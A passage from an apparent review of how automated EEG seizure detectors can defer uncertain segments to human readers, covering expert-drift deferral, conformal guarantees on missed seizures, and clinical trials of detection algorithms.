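Training a rule on a reader's past errors assumes that the reader will keep making the same ones. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. A rule that doesn't account for the time of day would defer too rarely early in the morning and too often later.

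Their method keeps the classifier fixed over time and lets the deferral output change. It uses a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one case to the next. For each new case, the network receives the case and whether the expert was right the last time the system deferred. It gets no information about how the expert would have done on cases the classifier decided, because the expert wasn't asked about them. A simpler version has a separate deferral output for each position in the working session, such as the tenth case or the fortieth.

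Mou and colleagues first tested this on sequences of 50 CIFAR-10 images, using simulated experts whose accuracy varied over the session as it had for three real people in CIFAR-10H. Compared with a standard system that ignored time, the recurrent version raised accuracy from 90.4% to 93.7% for the first person, 91.5% to 93.7% for the second and 93.9% to 94.8% for the third. When they replaced the simulated answers with the 200 that each person had actually given, in the original order, the gains were similar at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the last was too small to distinguish from chance.

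For chest X-rays, Mou and colleagues simulated a radiologist who tires during each day and recovers less towards the end of the week. They took the pattern from a study of radiology trainees and exaggerated it to make differences between methods visible. The average AUROC rose from 0.792 to 0.836 in one version and from 0.774 to 0.806 in another based on emergency work. On offensive tweets, with three invented patterns of fatigue or practice, accuracy rose by 0.9 to 1.4 points. No clinician took part in any of these tests, and Mou and colleagues write that the method must be validated with real clinicians before any high-stakes use.

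Most of the gain came from learning the usual pattern of the session. Withholding all feedback about the expert's recent answers reduced the gain by at most 0.36 points on the image task. Feedback helped more when the expert departed from the usual pattern, but it still added only 0.58 points when the first person's accuracy temporarily dropped by 15 points. The small benefit of feedback is encouraging for EEG, where checking a reader's answer requires a second reader. A hospital could start with the time since the shift began, which costs nothing to record.

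Taking cases away from a tired reader is risky. If the system wrongly rates the reader as unreliable, it defers less, sees fewer of the reader's answers, and so can't detect that the reader has recovered. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by sometimes choosing an option at random, in a setting where experts come and go and the system learns only whether the option it chose was right. The paper proves that the average loss per case approaches that of the best fixed rule of the same form. In seizure detection, the system could safely send the reader some extra segments at random, but it shouldn't randomly withhold a doubtful one.

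### What is missing for EEG

There appears to be no published deferral rule trained on the errors of real EEG readers. Becker and colleagues assume that the human annotates perfectly, which leaves no errors to learn from. The nearest work, *Labeler-hot Detection of EEG Epileptic Transients* (2019), concludes that experts have individual strengths, some perhaps in marking artifacts and others in marking the brief discharges called spikes, and that a detection algorithm can learn their styles. This suggests that readers' errors are at least partly predictable. Suitable data also exist. *Expert and deep learning model identification of iEEG seizures and seizure onset times* (Desai, Afzal and colleagues, 2023) had three epilepsy specialists separately annotate 3,874 channels of EEG from inside the skull. A developer could look for each specialist's errors by comparing their annotations with those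 of the other two, although agreement between specialists is an imperfect substitute for the truth.

In the behind-the-ear recordings, the clear-pattern detector flagged 14 of the 68 seizures that the neurologist had not recognised on that signal. A learned rule might save these detections, because it would keep the detector's answer where a reader would probably reject it.

But the same detector also raised 2.9 false flags a day, or roughly 640 over the 220 days, which a good reader would reject. Accepting every flag without review would add about 46 false alarms for each of the 14 seizures recovered. If a missed seizure is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, those false alarms outweigh the benefit. The rule would have to recognise and defer more than half of the false flags while keeping all 14 true ones, and 14 examples are very few to learn from.

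## The third view: set the threshold so that misses stay below a guaranteed limit

The first two views give a hospital a rule for choosing which segments to defer, but no limit on how many seizures that rule will miss. Supporters of the third view want such a limit before a model decides anything alone. The hospital chooses a miss rate it can accept, such as 5%, and a mathematically proven procedure finds a threshold that keeps the rate below that.

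The main argument for this view is that a model's probabilities are too unreliable to be the only safeguard. Bellotti and Zhao (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, stress that the guarantee of conformal prediction, explained below, holds however poor the model is, provided that new cases resemble those used to set the threshold. A poor model therefore leads to more reading for humans rather than more missed seizures, because the procedure has to defer more cases to meet the limit.

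Becker and colleagues would like seizure detectors to have a guaranteed sensitivity close to 100% for every patient, because a detector with good average sensitivity can still do badly in some patients. This matters when a doctor is trying to tell whether a new epilepsy drug has made a small difference. The methods below guarantee less, since their limits apply to an average over patients.

### Four ways to set the threshold

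| Starting point | What the hospital must supply | What it controls | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs | The cost of a miss, a false alarm and a review | Average loss, if the model's probabilities are correct | Costs are hard to name and probabilities are often wrong |
| Reading budget | Hours of reading available | The reader's workload | Any number of seizures may go unread |
| Target met on validation data | Labelled seizures and a target | The miss rate on those seizures | The rate on new seizures may be higher |
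| Bound with a stated probability | More labelled seizures, a limit and a probability | The miss rate on future seizures of the same kind | It requires more deferral, and fails if future cases differ |

Chow's rule uses costs to set the threshold. Those costs would be hard to set for an autopilot that must decide when to hand control back to the driver, an example from Geifman and El-Yaniv's *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). A reading budget avoids this problem but doesn't guarantee a limit on misses.

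Most developers would probably set the threshold to meet a target miss rate on validation data, and could easily overlook that the true miss rate may be higher. Suppose a developer adjusts the threshold until the detector misses 5 of 114 validation seizures, or 4.4%. Another 114 seizures would give a different count, and at 95% confidence the true miss rate could be as high as 9.0%.

The actual error rate can also differ from the target when the system is used on new patients. *Hybrid Ensemble Learning for EEG-Based Epileptic Seizure Forecasting* (2026) set a system that warns of seizures in advance to give 1.0 false alarms per hour on held-out data. The system averaged 1.25 per hour when tested on 24 patients, each left out of the training data in turn.

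### A bound on the errors among accepted cases

The user of Geifman and El-Yaniv's method picks a maximum error rate for the cases the classifier decides itself, and a small probability δ that the guarantee fails. Given a confidence score and a set of labelled cases, the algorithm then works as follows:

1. It sorts the labelled cases by confidence.
2. It tries a threshold in the middle and counts the errors among the cases above it.
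3. From that count it computes an upper bound *b* on the true error rate.
4. If *b* is below the user's maximum, it tries a lower threshold, which accepts more cases. Otherwise it tries a higher one.
5. It repeats this, halving the range each time, until it has found the threshold.

If the classifier made *e* errors on *n* accepted cases, *b* is the solution of

sum over *j* from 0 to *e* of C(*n*, *j*) × *b*^*j* × (1 − *b*)^(*n* − *j*) = δ,

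where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* cases out of *n*. The left side is the probability of seeing *e* errors or fewer if the true error rate were *b*. With a true rate above *b*, so few errors would happen less often than δ. The algorithm tries several thresholds, and each try is another chance of a wrong bound, so it divides δ by the number of tries.

On the CIFAR-10 photographs, Geifman and El-Yaniv set a limit of 1% errors with δ = 0.001, and used about 5,000 labelled images to find the threshold. The classifier got 0.79% of the accepted images in that set wrong, which gave an upper bound of 0.99% on its true error rate. On another 5,000 images, it accepted 78.6% and got 0.92% of those wrong. With thousands of labelled cases, the observed error rate needs to be only slightly below the limit for the guarantee to hold.

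Seizure detection needs a different error rate, because seizures are so rare that a detector that missed all of them would still meet a 1% limit on errors per five-minute block. Geifman and El-Yaniv leave controlling false negatives to future work, but their formula can do it if *n* counts seizures instead of blocks and *e* counts the seizures that nobody would read.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Gammerman, Vovk and their colleagues developed in the 1990s, replaces the single answer with a set of labels. The user chooses an error rate α, and the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α. The share of sets that contain the true label is the set coverage. In the most common version, a developer keeps *n* labelled cases out of training for calibration and then proceeds as follows:

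1. For each calibration case, compute a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true label.
2. Sort the scores and take the *k*-th smallest as the threshold, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. With 99 cases and α = 0.1, this is the 90th.
3. For a new case, compute the same score for every possible label and put a label in the set if its score is at or below the threshold.
4. Let the model decide if the set holds exactly one label, and defer if it holds both or none.

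If the threshold is 0.7, a label enters the set when the model gives it a probability of at least 0.3. A segment with a seizure probability of 0.1 gets only "no seizure", so the model classifies it. A segment with a seizure probability of 0.4 gets both labels and goes to the reader. If the threshold were 0.3, a label would need a probability of at least 0.7, so the second segment would get an empty set and still go to the reader.

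The proof uses the rank of the new case's score. If the new case is just like the 99 calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and whenever it is, the set contains the true label.

This guarantee covers all the sets together, whereas deferral depends on those with one label. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, work out the difference for two classes. A set with both labels is never wrong and an empty set always is, so the error rate among the cases the model decides is

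(α − share of empty sets) / share of one-label sets,

if exactly a fraction α of the sets are wrong. This rate can be very high. *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026) reports set coverage close to 90% for predicting early births from the electrical activity of the womb. But 72.7% of the sets held both labels and only 27.3% held one. If 10% of all the sets were wrong, then about 37% of the cases the model decided were wrong.

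Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, conclude that nobody should use conformal prediction to choose which cases to accept. Predictions are usually more accurate when the conformal set contains only one label. In *Smarter Together*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) used conformal prediction to help language models read heart rhythms and sleep stages, and precision was 95% to 97% on confident samples and 71% to 78% on uncertain ones. But Mehrtens and colleagues attribute such differences to the network's own confidence, which a developer could use directly. They recommend a bound like Geifman and El-Yaniv's instead.

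Rarity is the worse problem for seizures. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a fraction π of cases are events, prediction sets with coverage 1 − α are guaranteed to include the event label for only a fraction 1 − α/π of the events. For the patient with 2 seizure segments out of 900, π is about 0.0022, so any α above that guarantees nothing about seizures.

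Their audit of 123 lung cancer patients, 28 of whom died within two years, shows this in practice. The system either releases patients as low-risk or refers them for human review. When the researchers adjusted the model to the lower death rate in this group, the share of patients needing review fell from 100% to 42.5%. Overall set coverage barely changed, from 0.917 to 0.910, but the system now released 39% of the patients who died.

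### Conformal risk control

The remedy is to calibrate on the seizures alone and to limit the share missed. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend conformal prediction to any loss that can only fall as the system becomes more cautious. Missed seizures qualify, because deferring more EEG never causes an extra miss if the reader finds every seizure in it. (A later section drops that assumption.) The developer takes *n* labelled seizures and chooses the lowest deferral rate at which

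(seizures missed + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α.

Adding 1 counts the next seizure as already missed. If the next seizure were known too, one could choose the lowest deferral rate that kept the miss rate at or below α across all *n* + 1 seizures. Each of them is equally likely to be the next one, so the chance of missing the next seizure would be at most α. The actual rule defers at least as much because it counts that seizure as missed, so the same limit applies.

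The loss can also be a fraction between 0 and 1. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of growths in the gut, where the loss was the share of a growth's pixels that the model failed to mark. They set a limit of 10% and calibrated on 1,000 images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average loss was 9.87%.

The method does not work for the error rate among accepted cases, because that rate can rise when the system defers more. If the model decides 100 cases with 5 errors and then defers 20 that it had right, its error rate rises from 5% to 6.25%. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) gives a guarantee for this situation with an added margin, which is small if removing one calibration case hardly changes the threshold. *CRC-Router* (2026), a system for medical findings, instead limits the chance that a finding is both accepted and wrong,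 which never rises when the system defers more. When seizures are rare, that limit is as easy to meet as the 1% error rate above, so the limit has to apply to the share of seizures missed.

### How many seizures a guarantee takes

With no misses in *n* independent seizures, Geifman and El-Yaniv's formula for the upper bound *b* on the miss rate reduces to (1 − *b*)^*n* = δ. For 114 seizures and 95% confidence, *b* = 1 − 0.05^(1/114) ≈ 2.6%. So even with the perfect sensitivity that Becker and colleagues reached by deferring 50% or more of the data, the true miss rate could still be as high as 2.6%. To bring the bound below 1%, a developer would need 299 seizures without a miss.

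| Misses in the calibration data | Seizures needed for a 10% limit | For a 5% limit | For a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

The developer may use the same seizures to choose the deferral rate, without dividing δ, because misses only fall as deferral rises. But the confidence score must be fixed beforehand, and Becker and colleagues tuned theirs on the same patients. At their rate of about one seizure every two days, collecting 299 seizures would take around 580 days of EEG. Reading it at 56 minutes per day of EEG would take about 540 hours.

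Conformal risk control can meet a 1% limit with far fewer seizures (with no misses, 1/(*n* + 1) falls to 1% at 99), but it guarantees the limit only on average over all the calibration sets a developer might have collected. Some of those sets give a threshold that is too lax. With 99 seizures and no misses, there is a 37% chance (0.99^99) that the true miss rate is above 1%. A hospital that will use one threshold for years has only one calibration set, so a limit that holds with a stated probability is more relevant.

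The choice also affects how much data humans must read. With 114 seizures and a limit of 5%, a plain validation target allows 5 misses, conformal risk control allows 4, and a bound that holds with 95% probability allows only 1. The clear-pattern detector had to defer 36% of the data to reach about one miss.

### Exchangeability, and seizures that cluster within patients

All these calculations assume that the calibration cases and the future cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable, so nothing about a case reveals whether it came from the calibration data or arrived later. Geifman and El-Yaniv make the slightly stronger assumption that every case is drawn independently from the same population. A new hospital, a different amplifier or a change of drugs can break both assumptions. Mehrtens and colleagues trained a tumour classifier on tissue images from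 three clinics, and its set coverage fell below the target on images from two others. Changing only the mix of tumour and healthy images also broke the guarantee.

The assumption fails even within one hospital, because one person's seizures tend to look alike. The clear-pattern detector found every seizure in the median patient and none in some others, so a second seizure from the same patient adds less information than a seizure from a new patient. The 114 seizures came from only 42 patients. If the detector always found either all or none of a patient's seizures, they would count as only 42 independent trials, and the limit after no misses would be 6.9% instead of 2.6%. If the correlation between a patient's seizures were 0.5, the usual correction for clustering would give the equivalent of about 61 independent seizures and a limit of 4.8%.

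Lee, Barber and Willett (2023) adapt conformal prediction to data of this kind in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*. Their example is pupils from several classrooms, where the next pupil comes from a classroom outside the sample. They assume that whole groups are exchangeable with one another, and that cases are exchangeable within each group. With *K* groups for calibration, each gets a total weight of 1/(*K* + 1), which its cases share equally. The remaining 1/(*K* + 1) goes to the new group, which they treat as the worst possible. With 42 patients, the lowest limit this method could guarantee is 1/43, or 2.3%, however many seizures each patient had, so recording more patients helps more than recording the same ones for longer. The guarantee also holds only on average.

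### A test on EEG from new patients

In *Making Conformal Predictors Robust in Healthcare Settings* (February 2026), Chatterjee, Razin and colleagues tested conformal prediction on two EEG datasets from Temple University Hospital. TUEV sorts short events into six types: three kinds of epileptic discharge, eye movements, other artifacts and background. TUAB labels recordings as normal or abnormal. Neither dataset tests seizure detection itself, although the paper describes the task as seizure classification.

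The researchers trained the same kind of neural network five times and compared four methods:

- Standard conformal prediction uses one threshold for everybody.
- A reweighted version gives more weight to calibration samples that resemble the test data as a whole.
- A cluster version takes its threshold from the group of calibration samples nearest to the new one.
- A neighbourhood version calculates a new threshold for each sample from its most similar calibration samples.

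In one experiment they pooled all the samples and split them at random, so the same patient could appear in both calibration and testing. With a target of 0.80 on the event types, the neighbourhood method reached a set coverage of 0.87 and the standard method only 0.53. The neighbourhood method's sets held 1.22 labels on average and the standard method's held 0.90, so at least a tenth of the standard method's sets were empty. Reweighting did not help.

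The 0.53 is hard to explain, because a random split makes calibration and test samples exchangeable, and the standard method should then have reached about 0.80. Differences between patients can't account for the shortfall, because the split mixes the patients. An error in the code or a split that was not fully random seems more likely. Bellotti and Zhao warn that the guarantee also depends on correct software, and advise testing set coverage for that reason. Until somebody explains the figure, the neighbourhood method's 34-point advantage is weak evidence that the method is better.

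In the other experiment, the test patients were all new. Every method fell well short of the target on event types, and the results varied a lot between the five training runs. The gap was smaller on normal and abnormal recordings. This failure is less surprising, because the new patients were not exchangeable with the calibration samples. The design may also have contributed. Chatterjee and colleagues divided the training patients' data again into training, validation and calibration sets. If they split it by sample rather than by patient, the network had already learned from the calibration patients, and its scores on them would look too good. Calibrating on patients the network has never seen, as Lee and colleagues' method would require, might close some of the gap.

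Still, a hospital that relied on a stated 80% would have had no sign that anything was wrong until it checked the labels. Models can also be overconfident on unfamiliar recordings, which a later section examines.

### Calibrating per patient, recalibrating, and deferring more at first

Supporters of guarantees have three replies. One is to calibrate on the patient's own seizures, which removes the differences between patients. (The methods that Chatterjee and colleagues call personalised instead use similar samples from any patient.) But even an average guarantee requires 9 labelled seizures for a limit of 10% and 99 for a limit of 1%, and the patients in Leuven who had seizures averaged fewer than three each. The ten patients whom Viana and colleagues studied with recordings under the skin averaged 75 seizures, enough for a limit of 10% or even 5%, provided that their seizures did not change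 over the months. A compromise is to combine a few of the patient's own seizures with other people's, and *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) cites a framework for groups in which some cases have already been observed.

Another reply is to recalibrate as new data arrive. Mehrtens and colleagues restored the set coverage of their tumour classifier by recalibrating it on 1,000 images from the new clinics. Online methods adjust the threshold continually, and *Bridging the Compression-Precision Paradox* (2026) uses one in a system that writes EEG reports. But recalibration requires the true labels, and the hospital wouldn't know about a seizure in a block that nobody read. It would have to read a random sample of the undeferred EEG, as Viana and colleagues did with 10% of each recording. At 11% deferral, the clear-pattern detector missed about one seizure every 16 days. Reading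 a random tenth would reveal about one miss every 160 days of recording, which is too slow to catch a sudden change.

The last reply is to defer more at first and relax the rule as seizures accumulate. A conformal rule with a separate threshold for seizures does this automatically. With a 10% limit on misses, it includes "seizure" in every set until it has 9 seizures, so until then the model can't dismiss any block on its own. Li, Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern in their lung cancer audit, where the rule sent 99.7% of patients to review when the calibration data contained an average of 4.6 deaths, and still sent 85% when it contained 13.9. They regard this as a sign of too little data rather than a useful saving of work.

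A hospital with no calibration data would need to collect 99 seizures to guarantee an average miss rate of at most 1%, which would mean reading about 190 days of EEG in full, or 180 hours of work. Because seizures cluster within patients, the hospital must count patients instead, and finding 99 patients with seizures would take about 520 days of EEG and 480 hours of reading at the rates seen in Leuven. A large epilepsy centre could manage this within a few years. A small hospital would probably have to borrow calibration data, and the guarantee would then depend on whether its patients resemble those in the borrowed recordings.

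## The fourth view: no deferral, with a human reader for every recording or for none

The first three views all divide cases between the model and a human reader, but differ on how to choose which cases go to each. Two opposing camps would rather not divide them. One wants a person to be responsible for every recording, with the algorithm only marking or summarising the EEG. The other would let the algorithm decide alone once it is as accurate as an expert. Either way, it is clear whether a person or the algorithm missed a seizure, whereas with deferral that depends on a score the treating doctor may never see.

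### A person responsible for every recording

Hospitals today mostly have a human read every recording, at least in principle. According to *Seminar in Epileptology*, critical care software compresses the EEG into frequency displays and marks possible spikes and seizures. A neurophysiologist or epileptologist then checks the output, interprets it and writes the report. *From prehospital care to the emergency department*, a 2026 review of rapid EEG, finds that hospitals have mainly adopted AI that helps clinicians detect seizures rather than forecast them.

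The best argument for keeping a reader on every recording is that the reader can notice when the detector is failing. A deferral rule makes its worst errors in EEGs that nobody opens, so nobody learns from them. A reader also has information that most detectors aren't given, such as what the video shows, which drugs the patient takes and what question the doctor wants answered.

Commercial software fits this arrangement. Frankel, Lehmkuhle and colleagues (2021), in *Wearable Reduced-Channel EEG System for Remote Seizure Monitoring*, describe it as decision support, which marks stretches where a seizure is likely so that a specialist can read faster. In the test results they collect, several products cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found 75% to 81% of seizures. The number of false detections varied much more. The most widely used program, Persyst, made about 1 a day in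 its newest version at the time and 12 to 22 a day in the previous version. Because these products missed about a fifth to a quarter of seizures, there is good reason for a person to read the unmarked parts of the recording too.

Some cleared software alerts staff directly. *Monitoring the Burden of Seizures and Highly Epileptiform Patterns in Critical Care* tested Clarity, Ceribell's FDA-cleared program, on recordings from 353 adults. Clarity classifies 10-second segments as they arrive and computes the share with seizure activity over five minutes. When the share reaches 90%, or about 4.5 minutes, it raises a bedside alert for possible status epilepticus. Staff may receive the alert before any neurologist has looked at the EEG, although a neurologist can still overrule it.

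The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems for human oversight, so that a person can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The Act doesn't require a person to read every recording, so a carefully designed deferral rule could probably comply. An amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI in products that already need safety approval, which should include most seizure detectors.

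### A randomised trial in newborns

*Acute symptomatic seizures in newborns*, a 2024 review, lists only one randomised trial of automated seizure detection in newborns. Pavel, Rennie and colleagues reported that trial in *A machine-learning algorithm for neonatal seizure recognition* (2020). At eight hospitals in Ireland, the Netherlands, Sweden and the UK, they assigned 264 newborns who had suspected seizures or were at high risk of them to EEG monitoring with or without an algorithm called ANSeR. ANSeR displayed the probability of a seizure beside the cot and sounded an alarm when that probability passed 0.5.

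Staff could see the EEG itself in both groups and made all the decisions. Every hour they noted on a form whether they had recognised a seizure. Two experts later read each EEG in full without knowing which group the newborn was in. A seizure counted if their markings overlapped by at least 30 seconds, and an hour with at least one such seizure was a seizure hour. Staff got credit for a seizure hour if they had marked it on the form or had given an anti-seizure drug in that hour or the next.

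| Outcome | With the algorithm | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Newborns with seizures whom staff identified | 26 of 32 (81.3%) | 34 of 38 (89.5%) |
| Newborns without seizures whom staff thought had them | 15 of 96 (15.6%) | 10 of 92 (10.9%) |
| Seizure hours that staff identified | 177 of 268 (66.0%) | 177 of 391 (45.3%) |
| Seizure hours identified at weekends | 52 of 71 (73.2%) | 22 of 60 (36.7%) |
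| Newborns without seizures who got an unneeded anti-seizure drug | 10 of 96 (10.4%) | 4 of 92 (4.3%) |

The algorithm did not help staff identify more of the newborns who had seizures. The group without it did slightly better, though chance could explain the difference. But staff with the algorithm recognised more of the seizure hours, by 20.8 percentage points (95% interval 3.6 to 37.1). This matters because more total seizure activity is associated with worse development later. The gain was smaller than the 25 points the trial was designed to detect. Tapani, Nevalainen and colleagues (2022), in *Validating an SVM-based neonatal seizure detection algorithm*, call the algorithm's performance in the trial "underwhelming".

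The benefit was larger at weekends, when hospitals have fewer EEG experts on hand, and Pavel and colleagues suggest that less experienced hospitals might benefit more. This is plausible but poorly supported, because the researchers made the comparison after the trial and only 23 newborns had seizures at a weekend. If a lack of experts explained the difference, the benefit should also have been larger at night than by day, but it was smaller (18.9 points against 22.9).

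Pavel and colleagues conclude that the algorithm is safe because unneeded drug treatment did not rise significantly. Among newborns without seizures, though, the interval for the difference ran from −0.3 to 13.5 percentage points, so the trial was too small to rule out a real increase.

The choice of threshold shows how a support tool can fail. In earlier tests, ANSeR found 52.6% of seizures at a threshold of 0.5, with about one false alarm a day. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 raised detection to 75.0% but also raised false alarms to almost nine a day. Pavel and colleagues chose 0.5 for the trial because they feared that staff would silence an alarm that was often wrong. In the algorithm group, staff missed six newborns with seizures, and the alarm never sounded for two of them.

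Making someone responsible for a recording doesn't ensure that they will see the seizures in it, and the most awkward result for those who want a person to read everything is how much the staff missed. Bedside teams who had the EEG in front of them and had to fill in a form every hour failed to recognise more than half of the seizure hours without the algorithm, and a third of them with it. These teams had many other duties, and specialists reading a finished recording would presumably do better.

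### Readers who see everything, including the flags

In the study of four small scalp sensors from the opening section, Frankel and colleagues tested specialists on finished recordings. They tested the specialists and the algorithm separately and together. Three epilepsy specialists read recordings from 20 adults, ten of whom had a total of 24 seizures. Each specialist read every recording twice, once with the algorithm's flags and once without, in random order and without knowing that the recordings repeated. A seizure counted as found if at least two of the three specialists marked it.

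With flags, average sensitivity per patient rose from 61% to 68%, which was not statistically significant. The total number of seizures found fell from 11 to 9, although the algorithm had flagged 21. The average could rise while the total fell because some patients had one seizure and others had up to six. The specialists also recognised one fewer of the ten patients with seizures, and wrongly marked seizures in one more of the ten without.

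The specialists said afterwards that they had read each recording in full and then compared their markings with the flags, so the flags can't have saved much time. They also felt the algorithm flagged too much. One patient's recording had 99 false flags and 6 correct ones, and the specialists as a group accepted none of them. They had found one of those six seizures when they read the same EEG without flags.

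The study is small, and the specialists had never seen EEG from these sensors or been trained to use the flags. With practice they might trust the flags more. In this study, a full reading with flags took at least as much work as a full reading without them and was not clearly more accurate.

### Reading only the flags is already deferral

A hospital that wants to save time has to let its readers skip some of the EEG, most obviously the part the algorithm didn't flag. This is already a deferral rule, under which no one checks the algorithm's decisions on the unflagged EEG.

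It isn't even a good deferral rule, because developers usually set the flagging threshold to limit false alarms. The winner of the 2025 detection challenge marked a seizure only if its score passed 80%. *Large EEG-U-Transformer for Time-Step Level Detection Without Pre-Training* (2025) attributes the winner's few false detections and relatively low sensitivity to this threshold. If the scores were true probabilities, the first view's cost model would justify the threshold only if a missed seizure were 1.25 times as bad as one unnecessary review, whereas the earlier example made it 100 times as bad.

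The difference can be large. In the behind-the-ear study by Becker and colleagues, sensitivity rose from 64% to 89% when the tenth of the recording classified with the least confidence was added to the clear-pattern detector's flags.

Unfamiliar EEG is a particular danger without deferral. Tapani and colleagues built a neonatal detector that records "no seizure" when a 16-second segment differs too much from the training data or its amplitude is too high. They justify this by the principle of doing no harm, and it reduced false detections and improved agreement with experts. But if the reader sees only flags, no one reviews these segments. A deferral rule would send them to the reader.

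Several studies presented as assisted reading save time by having the human skip part of the EEG. *RAMSES* (2020) describes a tool for intensive care that reduces the EEG to be read "while retaining the vast majority of seizures", so some seizures are lost. Clarke, Karoly and colleagues, in *Computer-assisted EEG diagnostic review for idiopathic generalized epilepsy*, report the largest reduction in reading time. They trained a neural network on more than 6,000 epileptic discharges from 103 patients who had worn a portable EEG for 24 hours, then used it to review the EEG of seven others. Four of the seven had generalized epilepsy and three had attacks that only resembled seizures. The network found over 95% of the discharges, and human review time fell by 80% to 99% with no loss of diagnostic accuracy.

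Seven patients are far too few to show that this is safe. By the formula from the third view, zero wrong diagnoses in seven patients is compatible with a true error rate of up to 35%. The network also made one false detection a minute on average, or 1,440 a day. If a full reading takes two hours, an 80% saving leaves 24 minutes, or one second per false detection. The readers presumably dismissed false detections in groups, which is easier with brief discharges that look alike than with seizures. Clarke and colleagues tested an early version of Seer Assist, a commercial product.

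McWilliam and colleagues' REAL-ASE trial, which uses EEG recorded under the skin, is better designed to show what flag-only reading misses. It will follow 33 adults with epilepsy for six months. The developers trained the detector on scalp EEG from 490 people, then adjusted it using under-the-skin recordings from 32 people. In nine people, it found 89% of seizures on average, with 5.5 false detections a day. In the trial, technicians will remove the false detections, and the treating doctor will get a weekly report.

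A technician who spent 11 seconds on each flag, the speed in the study by Bhagubai and colleagues, would need about one minute per participant per day. Over the whole trial that is roughly 100 hours, compared with about 3,800 hours for reading all the EEG at 38 minutes per day of recording. If the technician looks at five minutes of EEG around each false flag, the algorithm alone still decides about 98% of the recording. Few doctors will have time to open the full EEG, although they can do so at any time.

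The trial is valuable because a research team will also review the raw EEG to establish the true seizure counts. The primary outcome compares how well the assisted counts and the patients' diaries each correlate with those true counts from month to month. A high correlation would be useful for judging whether a drug works, but it wouldn't show that few seizures are missed, because a detector that missed exactly half of them every month would correlate perfectly. McWilliam and colleagues will also report sensitivity, which better measures the share of seizures missed by flag-only reading.

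Few other studies measure this. *Artificial intelligence for automated detection of interictal epileptiform discharges*, a 2026 review, still lists missed clinically important events among the outcomes that researchers need to record in prospective tests of people working with AI.

### Letting the algorithm decide alone

Much of the same evidence can also support using no human reader. If readers miss many seizures and ignore correct flags, having them check the algorithm's output may make the result worse. A human reader also adds delay, which matters most for status epilepticus.

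The argument is strongest where there is no reader. *Artificial Intelligence for Improving the Management of People With Epilepsy* describes how a shortage of trained EEG readers delays diagnosis and treatment in low- and middle-income countries. An algorithm is useful there if it is better than a late reading or none, even if it doesn't match an expert.

The best-known evidence of expert-level reading is SCORE-AI, a neural network that classifies a routine EEG as normal or abnormal and sorts the abnormal ones into types. It was trained on 30,493 recordings annotated by 17 experts. *Rewiring the brain* summarises a comparison in which SCORE-AI correctly identified 90% of the recordings without abnormalities as normal, and the consensus of three experts identified 73.3%. SCORE-AI's sensitivity was 86.7% and the experts' was 93.3%. The review calls the sensitivities comparable, but missing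 13% of abnormal recordings instead of 7% would be a real drawback for an algorithm working alone. All four percentages are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests a small test set in which the sensitivities differed by only a couple of recordings.

SCORE-AI also has an easier task than a seizure detector. A routine EEG is short and gets a single verdict, so false alarms can't accumulate over several days. *The future of epilepsy care in the United Kingdom*, a 2026 roadmap, describes such systems as particularly suited to recognising recordings without epileptic discharges. It proposes that AI screen first EEGs in the community and pass some of them to experts, which is a form of deferral with whole recordings as the cases.

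*An Automated Classifier of Harmful Brain Activities for Clinical Usage* (2025) presents a network that sorts EEG segments into seizures, four related patterns and "other", and reports sensitivity and precision similar to those of individual experts. On one dataset of 1,794 patients, individual experts' votes on seizures had a sensitivity of 87.5% and a precision of 96.9%, measured against the experts' consensus. But seizures are far more common in selected segments than in a continuous recording, so matching experts on those segments doesn't mean the network would match them on a week of EEG.

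Tapani and colleagues compared their detector with two experts on nearly 87 days of EEG from 28 newborns. They used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, to test whether the detector agreed with the experts as well as the experts agreed with each other. At first it did not. After they retrained it on more varied data, the remaining gap in kappa was 0.077 in the 18 newborns left for testing, with an interval of −0.002 to 0.232. They counted the detector as non-inferior because the interval included zero.

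That is a weak standard, because a smaller study has a wider interval and so passes more easily. A stricter test would set the largest acceptable gap in advance and require the whole interval to lie below it. An interval that reaches 0.232 does not rule out a clearly inferior detector.

### How good detectors are on patients they have not seen

Continuous recordings from new patients are the fairest test of whether an algorithm could work alone. In *LookAroundNet*, Sverrisson and Guðmundsson (2026) trained a detector that classifies 16-second segments using both the segment and the EEG around it, as human readers do. Their best version averages three networks, which use the preceding 64 seconds, the following 64 seconds, and 32 seconds on either side, respectively. The table shows its results on four sets of recordings. The training data included other patients from the Temple and home collections.

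| Test recordings | Seizures | Detection sensitivity | False detections per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temple University Hospital, including intensive care | 469 | 69.2% | 3.4 | 89.0% |
| Siena, patients mostly in bed | 47 | 62.7% | 0.8 | 75.6% |
| Leuven, patients confined to a room | 182 | 49.0% | 0.4 | 46.2% |
| Home recordings over several days | 514 | 38.4% | 2.5 | 26.6% |

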